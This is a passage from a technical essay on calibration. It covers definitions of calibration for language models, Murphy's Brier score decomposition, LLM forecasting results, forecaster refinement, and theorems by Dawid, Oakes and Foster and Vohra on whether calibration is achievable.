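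With birthdays, for example, each person has 364 wrong dates in a 365-day year, so the threshold is 1/364. A blind guess would give each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so A contains the answers to which the model gives more probability than a blind guess would. Suppose a model knows the birthdays for 80% of prompts and spreads its probability evenly over all dates for the rest. Then 80% of its own answers are in A, and so are 80% of the correct answers, so δ is 0. Suppose a second model knows the same birthdays but, for each of the others, picks one date at random and always gives it. All of its answers are then in A, but only about 80% of the correct ones are, so δ is about 0.2. Both models are wrong equally often, but the second has a higher δ because it is falsely confident in its guesses.

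To estimate δ, Kalai and colleagues suggest that an auditor take a sample of training texts and a sample of the model's outputs, find the probability the model assigns to each text, and compare the share of each sample above the threshold. With 1,000 birthday answers in each sample, the sampling error would typically be less than two percentage points. Texts the model has not trained on would be safer than training texts, because memorized texts can have unusually high probabilities. The auditor also needs to know roughly how many erroneous responses are possible, which is easy for birthdays but hard for essays.

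If both definitions use the same outcomes, δ cannot exceed the exact version of Mis(g, p). The set A consists of whole groups of outputs with equal probability, so averaging p within those groups does not change p(A). Total variation distance is the largest difference over all sets, so it is at least δ, the difference on A. It can be larger than δ because a model can have a gap of zero at this threshold and large gaps at others.

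### Grouping responses by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues turn the language model into an ordinary classifier. They use a function B that assigns each response to one of K classes, for example by its meaning. The probability of class k for prompt c is the total probability of all responses in that class:

π(k | c) = Σ p̂(r | c), summed over all r with B(c, r) = k

Let k* be the class with the highest probability, let m be that probability, and let y be the reference answer. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if

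P(B(c, y) = k* | m) = m.

This is confidence calibration applied to classes of responses. When B groups responses by meaning, the result is called semantic calibration. Suppose a model answers the question about France with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 20%, "The capital of France is Paris" 10%, "Rome" 20% and "Berlin" 10%. After grouping, its confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated at that level if its top answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has this confidence. Someone who looked only at the most likely string would see 40% confidence and 70% accuracy, and wrongly conclude that the model was underconfident.

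Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and estimate each class's probability as its share of the sample. For most questions, another language model extracts a short answer from each response and groups the answers into classes. For some math problems, matching the text of the final answers is enough.

The definition works for any function B, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping but not for another. For example, if B sorted responses by language, calibration would concern only how often the answers were in French or English.

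Like confidence calibration, semantic calibration ignores how the model divides the remaining 30% between Rome and Berlin. It also concerns the accuracy of the top answer, not of a sampled one. Grouping answers by meaning can be difficult too. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask which class "probably heads" should belong to when the question is how a coin landed, and add that a realistic response may describe many events at once. A common solution for long responses is to check each factual claim separately, but Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, warn that grouping responses and judging claims can introduce errors of their own.

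### Entropy calibration

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a definition that avoids grouping altogether. It compares two averages of −log p̂, one over text that the model writes and one over text that people write. In the version with prompts by Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, a model is entropy calibrated if

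A model p̂ that writes text is calibrated if the average negative log-probability it assigns to its own responses equals the average it assigns to responses written by people. Formally, H(p̂) = L(p̂), where both H(p̂) and L(p̂) are the expected value E[−log p̂(r | c)] for a response r in context c. For H(p̂), the responses are sampled from the model, and for L(p̂), they are written by people.

The entropy calibration error is |H(p̂) − L(p̂)|, where H is the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain its output is, and L is its log loss on human text. Entropy is the log loss the model would have if its probabilities were right, so comparing the two is the text version of the log-loss test by Knüppel and colleagues.

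The earlier model, which gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other on every yes-or-no question, has an entropy of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). Its log loss is also 0.61 when the first answer is right 70% of the time. If that answer is right only 60% of the time, the log loss rises to 0.70, above the entropy, which means the model is overconfident. In longer text, Cao and colleagues explain, a model with too much entropy sounds incoherent and one with too little becomes repetitive. The entropy of each step can also drift upward as a text gets longer, because the model continues from its own earlier mistakes. Braverman and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose effective number of choices for the next token was about 24 on human text but 61 on its own text.

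Entropy calibration compares only two averages, so a very poor model can be entropy calibrated. Braverman and colleagues note that the upward drift does not affect a unigram model, which draws each word at random according to its overall frequency. Such a model produces a jumble of words, but it is entropy calibrated because its average −log p̂ depends only on how often each word occurs, which is the same in its output as in human text.

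The different definitions can be compared on the six-statement models g and h and the trigram model:

| | Model g | Model h | Trigram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Miscalibration, Mis | 0 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Single-threshold gap, δ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Log loss on the text | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.35 |

Each example has only two possible errors, so the threshold for δ is 0.5. None of the models gives any output a probability that high, so δ is zero for all three. Entropy calibration detects that h is overconfident but misses the trigram model's mixed-up pronouns. Model g passes every test in the table, since exact generative calibration implies entropy calibration when both use the same outcomes. If each group of equally likely outputs has the same total probability in the text as in the model, the average of −log p̂ must also be the same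 in both.

### Matching text and matching truth

Generative calibration, the single-threshold gap, token-level calibration and entropy calibration all compare the model with the distribution of text. When the reference answers are correct, semantic calibration compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are right. These comparisons measure different things because how often people write a statement can differ from how likely it is to be true.

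Suppose one in a million statements in the training distribution is a true report of what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch. A model that matches this distribution exactly generates the report with a probability of one in a million. The probability is tiny because there are so many other things to write about, not because the lunch is in doubt. If asked what she ate, the same model could give the right answer with a probability close to 100%. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) uses separate symbols for the expected frequency of a text and the probability that it is true.

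Informal summaries sometimes confuse the two kinds of calibration. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, write that when a calibrated model gives some statements a probability of about q, a share q of those statements is true. But their formula, following Kalai and Vempala, compares g with p. Model g in the six-statement example is perfectly calibrated by that formula, even though two of the four statements it generates with probability 5% are true (50%), as are both of the statements it generates with probability 40%.

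For the informal condition to hold exactly, there must be only one true statement. If a share q of the statements with probability q are true, then the number of true statements in each group of statements with the same probability equals the group's total probability. These totals add up to 1, so only one statement is true. The condition makes sense for a multiple-choice question with one right answer, but not for a model that writes freely about a world with many facts.

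Text can be a poor guide to truth even for a question with one right answer. If 80% of the people who write about a question repeat the same misconception, a model that assigns the misconception 80% probability matches the text but is wrong 80% of the time. B-calibration therefore concerns correctness when its reference answers come from an answer key, but the same formula tests the match with text when they are what people wrote.

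Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities are generally unsuitable as estimates of how likely events are, partly because people do not report events in proportion to how often they happen. They cite a finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, possibly because people have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its response. This avoids confusing the probability of words with the probability of events, but the stated probabilities still need to be checked against outcomes. The case against token probabilities is weaker for question answering, where the grouped probabilities of many base models match their accuracy well.

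### Choosing what the model should match

Hu and colleagues distinguish four targets for calibration and argue that a wide range of familiar failures can be understood as missing one of them:

| Type of calibration | What is checked | Target | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution that the user requests | Giving "5" over 60% of the probability when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
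| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is correct | Stating confidently that "strawberry" contains two Rs |
| Distributional | The spread of valid outputs | A reference distribution of valid outputs | Writing stories with the same few clichés |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own competence, or of the value of an action | Actual success or usefulness | Using a tool for a task that the model could do without it |

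A coin toss can involve four kinds of calibration. Suppose a user tells a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. If the user asks it to simulate a toss, it should answer "heads" 70% of the time. If the user asks for its best prediction, it should always answer "heads", with 70% confidence. If the user wants a story about a coin toss, there is no correct result, but the model's stories should be suitably varied. And if the model can call a random-number generator, it needs to judge whether it can simulate the toss well enough without one. Hu and colleagues report that models often fail to simulate the toss at the right rate even when they can state the 70% correctly.

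Some of these targets are clearer than others. A requested distribution is explicit, and claims can be checked against an answer key. Hu and colleagues apply the condition for rain forecasts to confidence in claims, with a correct answer in place of rain. The same condition works for the model's estimate of its own competence if each attempt either succeeds or fails. It doesn't apply directly to the usefulness of an action, because usefulness is not a frequency.

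The range of valid answers is the hardest target to specify, because someone has to choose the reference distribution. Hu and colleagues mention studies that compare models with human writers and with web search results, and these references may differ. A model that matched existing stories perfectly would repeat their clichés as often as human authors do. Someone who wants stories to reflect how people live would need a different reference, and the same model could count as miscalibrated against it.

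## How far apart can calibration and accuracy be?

A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate, or accurate without being calibrated. Someone who knows only how often it rains can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting that rate every day. A forecaster whose top answer is always right can still be badly calibrated if they give that answer too low a probability. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the score that separates the two.

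### Murphy's decomposition

Let κ be the frequency of rain among all days that receive the same forecast f, so κ = E[Y | f], and let ȳ be the overall frequency of rain. The error f − Y is the sum of f − κ and κ − Y. Squaring this sum and averaging over all days gives

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − κ)²] + E[(κ − Y)²].

The cross term disappears because f − κ is constant among days with the same forecast, while κ − Y averages to zero over those days. Within such a group, the average of (κ − Y)² is κ(1 − κ). Over all days this comes to ȳ − E[κ²], and since E[κ²] = ȳ² + E[(κ − ȳ)²], the result is

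Brier score = E[(f − κ)²] − E[(κ − ȳ)²] + ȳ(1 − ȳ)
= miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a forecast and the frequency of the event on days with that forecast. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although lower values are better. Resolution is the spread of those frequencies around the overall frequency, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is the same for every forecaster. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives resolution and uncertainty from the law of total variance, under which the variance of the outcomes is the variance within groups of days with the same forecast plus the variance between those groups.

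Suppose it rains on 30% of days, so the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Forecaster C divides the days into the same two groups as B but gives 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
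|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

B's resolution is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12. C has the same resolution because its forecasts sort the days into the same two groups. C's forecasts are always off by 10 points, which adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the score. C therefore easily beats A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and C has an expected calibration error of 0.1.

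C's forecasts are also easier to correct. Anyone with a record of them can read 100% as 90% and 0% as 10%, which makes them the same as B's. Nobody can improve A's forecasts this way, because they don't separate wetter days from drier ones. The 0.12 difference between A's and B's Brier scores is a form of grouping loss, the error added by giving the same forecast to days with different chances of rain. Resolution doesn't depend on the forecasts' numerical values, so someone who gives 0% before every rainy day and 100% before every dry day has the highest possible resolution, 0.21, and the worst possible Brier score, 1.

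Forecaster A always states the overall frequency, or base rate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an account of prediction tournaments, describes the uncertainty term as "the score to beat", because a forecaster can achieve it by knowing only the base rate. Analysts often report a skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster improves on this baseline. The skill score is 57% for B and 52% for C.

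Calibrated forecasts, such as A's and B's, do have the advantage that users can correctly predict their average error from the forecasts alone. Someone who believes a forecast f expects a squared error of f(1 − f). This averages 0.21 for A and 0.09 for B, exactly their Brier scores. C's forecasts imply a score of zero, but its actual score is 0.10. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes this predictability as a benefit of calibration for decision-makers.

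Every proper score has a similar decomposition. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits this result to a 2009 paper by Bröcker, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a version that combines resolution and uncertainty into one term. But log loss ranks these three forecasters differently. With natural logarithms, it is 0.61 for A, 0.33 for B, and infinite for C, because some of C's 0% forecasts are wrong.

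With real data, the size of each part depends on how analysts group the forecasts. If every forecast forms its own group, the frequency in each group is 0 or 1. The estimated resolution then equals the uncertainty, and the estimated miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, however good the forecasts are. Analysts therefore group similar forecasts into bins, as they do for expected calibration error. The three parts then add up to the Brier score only approximately, unless all forecasts in each bin are the same.

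### Forecasters measured on both

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. For Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, the paper reports the parts of the Brier score separately for events before and after a date chosen to reflect when the Claude models' training data ended:

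| | Events up to the end of 2024 | Events from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus was better calibrated but less informative on the later events. Its resolution may have dropped because its training data included some of the earlier outcomes. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for both miscalibration and resolution, so chance could also explain some of the change.

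Opus's Brier score was 0.014 lower on the later events, but the base-rate forecaster's score fell by 0.018 because the later outcomes were less evenly balanced between yes and no. Opus's lead over the base rate therefore shrank from 0.026 to 0.022, so its lower score does not show that it had become more skilled. Perfect recalibration could have removed only the 0.012 of error due to miscalibration on the later events. Resolution was 0.034, about a sixth of its maximum, so most of the remaining error came from not knowing which events would happen.

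On the later events, the four Claude models in the study scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base-rate forecaster. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.234. This is above the uncertainty term, which means its miscalibration outweighed its resolution, so users would have done better to ignore its forecasts and state the base rate.

One experiment improved people's calibration with little effect on their resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts, so the highest possible resolution was 0.25. After a first round of judgments, participants practiced while seeing the predictions of an AI classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw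 the classifier's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for a classifier that accurate. In this group, miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while resolution rose by only 0.010 from 0.058, an increase not credibly larger than in the other two groups.

The participants in this group mostly learned to give less extreme probabilities. They gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% almost half the time before seeing the classifier's predictions and less than 40% of the time afterwards. They did not become noticeably better at telling which cells were hard to judge.

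The classifier itself shows how much calibration can vary at a fixed accuracy. Its original probabilities had a miscalibration of 0.036. For another group of participants, the researchers moved the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, without moving any across 50%. This recalibration cut miscalibration to 0.005 and left every yes-or-no classification the same, so accuracy stayed at 94%. Participants who saw the recalibrated version did not become better calibrated.

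Researchers can also split forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a language model with different scoring rules as the reward, then measured how much each component contributed to their gains over the untrained model. Similar gains in Brier score came from different mixtures of the three. Training on the Brier score brought one of the largest gains in information but reduced noise little, while training on log loss reduced noise the most.

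### Refinement

Resolution measures how informative forecasts are with a single number, but two forecasters can be informative about different things. In 1983 the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg proposed a stricter comparison called refinement. As formulated in *Refinement as a Service* (Tang and Zhang, 2026), one calibrated forecaster refines another if someone who sees only the first one's forecasts could simulate the second's. The simulation may involve chance but no other information about the case.

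B refines A, because anyone can reproduce A's forecasts by replacing each of B's with 30%. A does not refine B, because A's forecasts do not show which days B would call wet. A forecaster who refines another always has at least as much resolution, but higher resolution does not guarantee refinement. Suppose a calibrated forecaster D gives 0% on half of all days and 60% on the other half. D's resolution is 0.09, lower than B's 0.12. But nobody could simulate D from B's forecasts, because any group of days picked out using B's forecasts has rain on at least 10% of them, while D can identify days when it never rains. Nobody could simulate B from D's forecasts either, because no group of days picked out using D's forecasts has rain on more than 60% of them.

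Calibrated forecasts can sometimes be combined into one that refines them both. Tang and Zhang give an example with three equally common types of user who may click on an advertisement. One platform predicts a click rate of 30% for types 1 and 2 and 70% for type 3. Another predicts 10% for type 1 and 60% for types 2 and 3. We can deduce the rate for type 2 only because both platforms are calibrated. Type 1 must have a rate of 10%, and types 1 and 2 must average 30%, so type 2 must have a rate of 50%. The combined predictor gives 10%, 50% and 70%, and its resolution is 0.062, compared with 0.036 and 0.056 for the two platforms.

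Two calibrated predictors that contain different information cannot always be combined into a finer calibrated predictor. In Tang and Zhang's second example, there are four types of user. One platform predicts a click rate of 30% for types 1 and 2 and 70% for types 3 and 4, while the other predicts 40% for types 1 and 3 and 60% for types 2 and 4. These averages are consistent with any click rate for type 1 from 0% to 40%, so the platforms need more data to calculate a finer calibrated prediction.

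### When a miscalibrated forecaster is more useful

Refinement as defined so far applies only to calibrated forecasters. To include C, we can compare what happens to people who act on the forecasts. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast reaches a threshold t. Carrying it on a dry day costs t, and getting caught in the rain without it costs 1 − t. In the umbrella example in the first section, t was 10%, and as there, the rule is the best one if the forecasts are calibrated. The total costs over 100 days are:

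| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 30% | 21 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

B is never worse than A because it refines A. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s, in the language of statistical experiments, that one calibrated forecaster refines another exactly when the first is at least as useful for every decision. D is more useful than B at thresholds below 30%, and B is more useful between 30% and 90%. C beats A at thresholds between 10% and 90% but does worse outside this range. Someone who would be badly harmed by unexpected rain is therefore better off with A's uninformative 30% than with C's false certainty that it will stay dry.

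The Brier score is twice the average cost per day when all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally. On a dry day with forecast f, each threshold t up to f leads to a cost of t, and these costs add up to f²/2. On a rainy day the costs add up to (1 − f)²/2. C's better Brier score therefore means C is more useful than A on average over thresholds, but not for every user.

In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) extend this comparison to any two forecasters of a yes-or-no event, calibrated or not. They assume that users take the forecasts at face value and choose the action that looks best, from any number of options. They prove that one forecaster is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when it leads to no higher costs at any threshold. They also define an informativeness gap, the largest advantage that one forecaster has over another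 in any suitably scaled decision, which equals twice the largest difference in cost per day. C has an advantage of up to 0.30 over A, at a threshold of 30%, and A has an advantage of up to 0.15 over C, at thresholds close to zero.

Applied to a base-rate forecaster, the theorem gives a simple test. A miscalibrated forecaster is at least as useful for every decision if two conditions hold:

- For every threshold t below the base rate, the event happens in at most a share t of the cases with forecasts below t.
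- For every threshold t above the base rate, the event happens in at least a share t of the cases with forecasts of t or more.

C fails the first condition because it rains on 10% of the days with a 0% forecast. Feng and colleagues give an example that passes. It rains on half of all days, and on 99% of days the forecaster correctly gives 0% or 100%. On the remaining days, it rains 51% of the time when the forecast is 49%, and 49% of the time when the forecast is 51%. This forecaster is miscalibrated but better than a constant forecast of 50% for any decision.

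The paper contrasts this with a forecaster who gives 99% before every rainy day and 1% before every dry day, and states that for some decisions this forecaster is worse than a constant 50%. The paper's own theorem implies that it is never worse. At thresholds below 1% or above 99%, both lead to the same decisions, and at thresholds in between, the 99%/1% forecaster makes no mistakes. Too much caution can waste information, but in this example, unlike C's excessive certainty, it never makes the forecasts worse than the base rate.

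Feng and colleagues also compared four language models on weather and Bitcoin forecasts. In one rain task, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Alibaba's Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252) but a slightly worse expected calibration error (0.365 against 0.358). They picked this task because the two standard measures disagreed. Qwen was more useful at low thresholds, by up to 0.082 on the paper's scale, and Gemini was more useful at high ones, by up to 0.215.

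Recalibration can make forecasts less useful even when it reduces their expected calibration error. Feng and colleagues tested six common methods on these models. Temperature scaling, which uses a single parameter to make all forecasts more or less extreme, led to a loss of more than 0.05 for at least one decision in nearly half of the cases. Histogram binning, which replaces every forecast in a bin with the frequency observed there, did so in about 30%. Binning can reduce resolution because it merges forecasts that had different meanings. Temperature scaling keeps different forecasts distinct, but its single parameter can improve calibration in one part of the range while worsening it in another.

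### Limits for the top answer

With more than two possible answers, calibration limits accuracy only through the model's average confidence. For a confidence-calibrated model with top answer ŷ and confidence m, averaging over all questions gives

P(Y = ŷ) = E[m],

so top-answer accuracy equals average confidence. If there are K possible answers, the top one has a probability of at least 1/K, and accuracy must therefore lie between 1/K and 1.

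Even the strongest standard form of calibration, auto-calibration, does not narrow this range further. Suppose all K answers are equally common, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 on a share s of the questions. On the rest, it gives every answer a probability of 1/K and picks one at random as its top answer. This model is auto-calibrated, and its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/K, which takes every value from 1/K to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a perfectly calibrated model could therefore score anywhere from 25% to 100%.

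In the other direction, accuracy allows a very large calibration error. Take a model whose top answer is right on a share a of the questions. Suppose it gives those answers a confidence barely above 1/K and gives its wrong answers a confidence of 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then almost 1 − 1/K when it is right and exactly 1 when it is wrong. The expected calibration error approaches

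a(1 − 1/K) + (1 − a) = 1 − a/K.

If a model has accuracy a on questions with K options, its calibration error can't exceed 1 − a/K, which is 0.775 for four options and 90% accuracy. For a group of answers with confidence m and accuracy κ, the gap between the two is at most 1 − κ if the model is overconfident and at most κ − 1/K if it is underconfident. Both bounds are at most 1 − κ/K, and averaging this over all groups gives 1 − a/K.

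This model's confidence is misleading at face value, but low confidence always means that the answer is right, so someone who knows the pattern can tell exactly which answers to trust. Recalibration would make the confidence reliable at face value.

A more common failure is to claim certainty about every answer, which gives a model with accuracy a a calibration error of 1 − a, or 0.1 at 90% accuracy. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy by more than this, so a highly accurate model cannot be very overconfident on average, but it can be very underconfident. For example, a model that is right every time on a four-option test but has only slightly more than 25% confidence in each answer has a calibration error of almost 0.75.

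### Sampled answers

A generator that samples its responses has a further disadvantage. Suppose an auto-calibrated model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The top answer is right 60% of the time. To be right, a sampled answer must match the true one, which happens with probability

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44.

The error rate is therefore 56% when the model samples and 40% when it always gives the top answer, although the forecast is the same.

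Sampling can never beat the top answer on average if a model is confidence calibrated. Whatever the right answer is, the model samples it with probability at most m, while the top answer is right with probability m. There is also a limit to how much worse sampling can be. The model samples its top answer with probability m, and that answer is right with probability m, so a sampled answer is right at least m² of the time. Its error rate is at most

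1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m),

which is less than twice the top answer's error rate of 1 − m. For a calibrated model with 90% confidence, sampling can raise the error rate from 10% to as much as 19%. With 99% confidence it can raise it from 1% to 1.99%.

Calibration and accuracy are furthest apart in models that have no information about the question. Suppose a generator must state people's birthdays and picks each of the 365 dates with equal probability. If all birthdays are equally common, this generator is auto-calibrated, since it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date is right for one person in 365. But it is wrong 99.7% of the time. Choosing the top answer does not help, because all dates are equally likely.

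The single-threshold gap δ that Kalai and colleagues use is also zero for this generator, since its probabilities of 1/365 are below their threshold of 1/364. As in the earlier birthday example, δ is still zero if the generator always gives the correct date for a share s of the birthdays and picks uniformly at random from all 365 dates for the rest. Its error rate is then (1 − s) × 364/365, which ranges from 0 to 99.7% depending on s.

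An error rate of 100% is possible even with δ = 0. If a generator always avoided the right date and spread its probability evenly over the other 364, each of those would have a probability of exactly 1/364, which is not above the threshold. Full calibration would rule this out, because dates with a probability of 1/364 would have to be right one time in 364.

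## Can a forecaster be calibrated without knowing anything?

A base-rate forecaster knows little beyond how often it rains. A forecaster who doesn't know even that can still be calibrated, whatever the weather, if he chooses some of his forecasts at random. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration*, after Dawid's 1982 theorem started a debate over whether a rational forecaster must expect to be calibrated.

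### Dawid's theorem

Dawid considered a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. An incoherent forecaster could accept bets that he considers individually fair but that together are certain to lose him money. Dawid's forecaster starts with a joint probability distribution Π over everything he might ever observe. Each day he forecasts tomorrow's weather by conditioning Π on what he has seen so far, including how his earlier forecasts turned out.

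An examiner then selects days for a test. She might take all days with a forecast close to 30%, or all days that follow a rainy day. She may use any rule that settles whether to include a day before its weather is known. Among the days she has selected up to day k, let p be the share that were rainy and π the average forecast. If the number of selected days grows without limit, the theorem states that

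p − π → 0 with probability 1 according to Π.

The proof relies on each forecast being the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome. Given what he knows, he expects each error (outcome minus forecast) to be zero on average. The variance of each error is at most 1/4, so after n selected days he expects the size of the average error to be at most about 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days. The examiner must select each day before seeing its weather, because otherwise she could select only dry days.

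The theorem also depends on feedback. Someone who answers a thousand questions before seeing any solutions may coherently suspect that her answers all err in the same direction. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) consider events that the forecaster treats as interchangeable in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. Without feedback, she expects to be calibrated on them if and only if she regards them as independent.

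Dawid found his own result troubling because the probability in it is the forecaster's own, so the forecaster must be certain that he will be calibrated before he makes any forecasts. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. Suppose someone states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the temperature exceeds it on 80% of days over a long period. A coherent forecaster can't respond by raising his next median, because he already took this record into account when he chose it. Raising it would mean holding two different probabilities for the same event on the same information.

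The certainty also conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, the principle that forecasters should not give zero probability to anything that might happen. Dawid accepted zero probability for events such as a dart hitting one exact point, but he did not think miscalibration was negligible in that way. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system for medical diagnosis and replace those probabilities if they fail, even though doing so is incoherent.

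In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent, and is also certain that he will be calibrated. Kadane added that nobody could state Π, since it must contain a response to every possible future observation and discovery. This makes the result less paradoxical, because forecasters who doubt their own calibration are not reasoning from one complete distribution, so the theorem does not describe them.

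### Oakes's theorem

Dawid thought that only a distribution that could never be miscalibrated would avoid the conflict, and he doubted that one existed. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved in one page that none exists. For any forecasting method, Oakes imagined weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast is x, the probability of rain is x + ½ when x is at most ½, and 1 − x when x is higher. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. No forecast equals the resulting probability of rain, so any forecast that the method keeps using will be wrong in the long run.

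Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) uses a simpler adversary, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Every forecast is therefore off by at least 50 percentage points. The adversary can always do this to a deterministic forecaster, because anyone who knows the forecaster's method can work out the next forecast from the past.

One of Dawid's examples is a Bayesian who forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. Against this adversary, his record begins as follows:

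| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Weather | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

It never rains after a 50% forecast and always rains after a lower one, but the lower forecasts approach 50% over time. Anyone who pools forecasts of 49% and 50% will eventually see rain on half of those days, so the forecasts will look calibrated. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, define a "continuous" form of calibration that pools nearby forecasts, and show that deterministic methods can guarantee it for any sequence of weather. Oakes's theorem therefore depends on treating almost equal forecasts as different. The exact expected calibration error is fragile for the same reason.

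Belot strengthened the negative result. He requires calibration only on two groups of days, those with forecasts below 50% and all others. For any deterministic forecaster, the weather sequences that meet even this requirement are rare in a topological sense. This can be shown with a game in which two players take turns adding a stretch of days to the record. On each of her turns, one player can follow the adversary's rule until the average error in one of the groups reaches 25 points. She has infinitely many turns, so the two errors can't both settle at zero, whatever the other player does. Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed at a task even though failure is typical.

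However, topologically rare sequences can still be probable. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated only if it rains on half of all days in the long run. Sequences with that frequency are rare in Belot's sense, but a fair coin produces one with probability 1. His objection is strongest for a forecaster who has no reason to consider some sequences more likely than others.

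### Calibration by randomizing

Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can defeat the adversary by randomizing. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except his random choices. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that the paper appeared seven years after its first version.

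Hart found a short proof in 1995. It treats forecasting as a T-day game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker", in which the forecaster can choose from only N evenly spaced forecasts. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

1. Suppose the rainmaker had to reveal her strategy first, including any use of chance. The forecaster could then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted forecast.
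2. Rounding would put him off by at most 1/(2N), and chance would add at most ½√(N/T) on average. If T = N³, these add up to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an expected calibration error of 10 points or less.
3. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a game with finitely many strategies the forecaster can do equally well if he must choose first, as long as he may randomize. So a single random strategy achieves this error against every possible rainmaker.

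The third step is surprising because having a key for every lock doesn't usually mean that one key opens them all. The argument needs a million days to bring the guaranteed error down to one point.

Hart's proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it. Foster and Hart provide a simple one, which keeps past errors in balance. For example, suppose that the permitted forecasts are multiples of 10%. Days with a 40% forecast have had ten more rainy days than the forecasts implied, and days with a 50% forecast have had ten fewer. The forecaster now tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%:

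- If it rains, he either adds 0.6 to the error at 40% or removes 0.5 from the error at 50%.
- If it stays dry, he either removes 0.4 from the error at 40% or adds 0.5 to the error at 50%.

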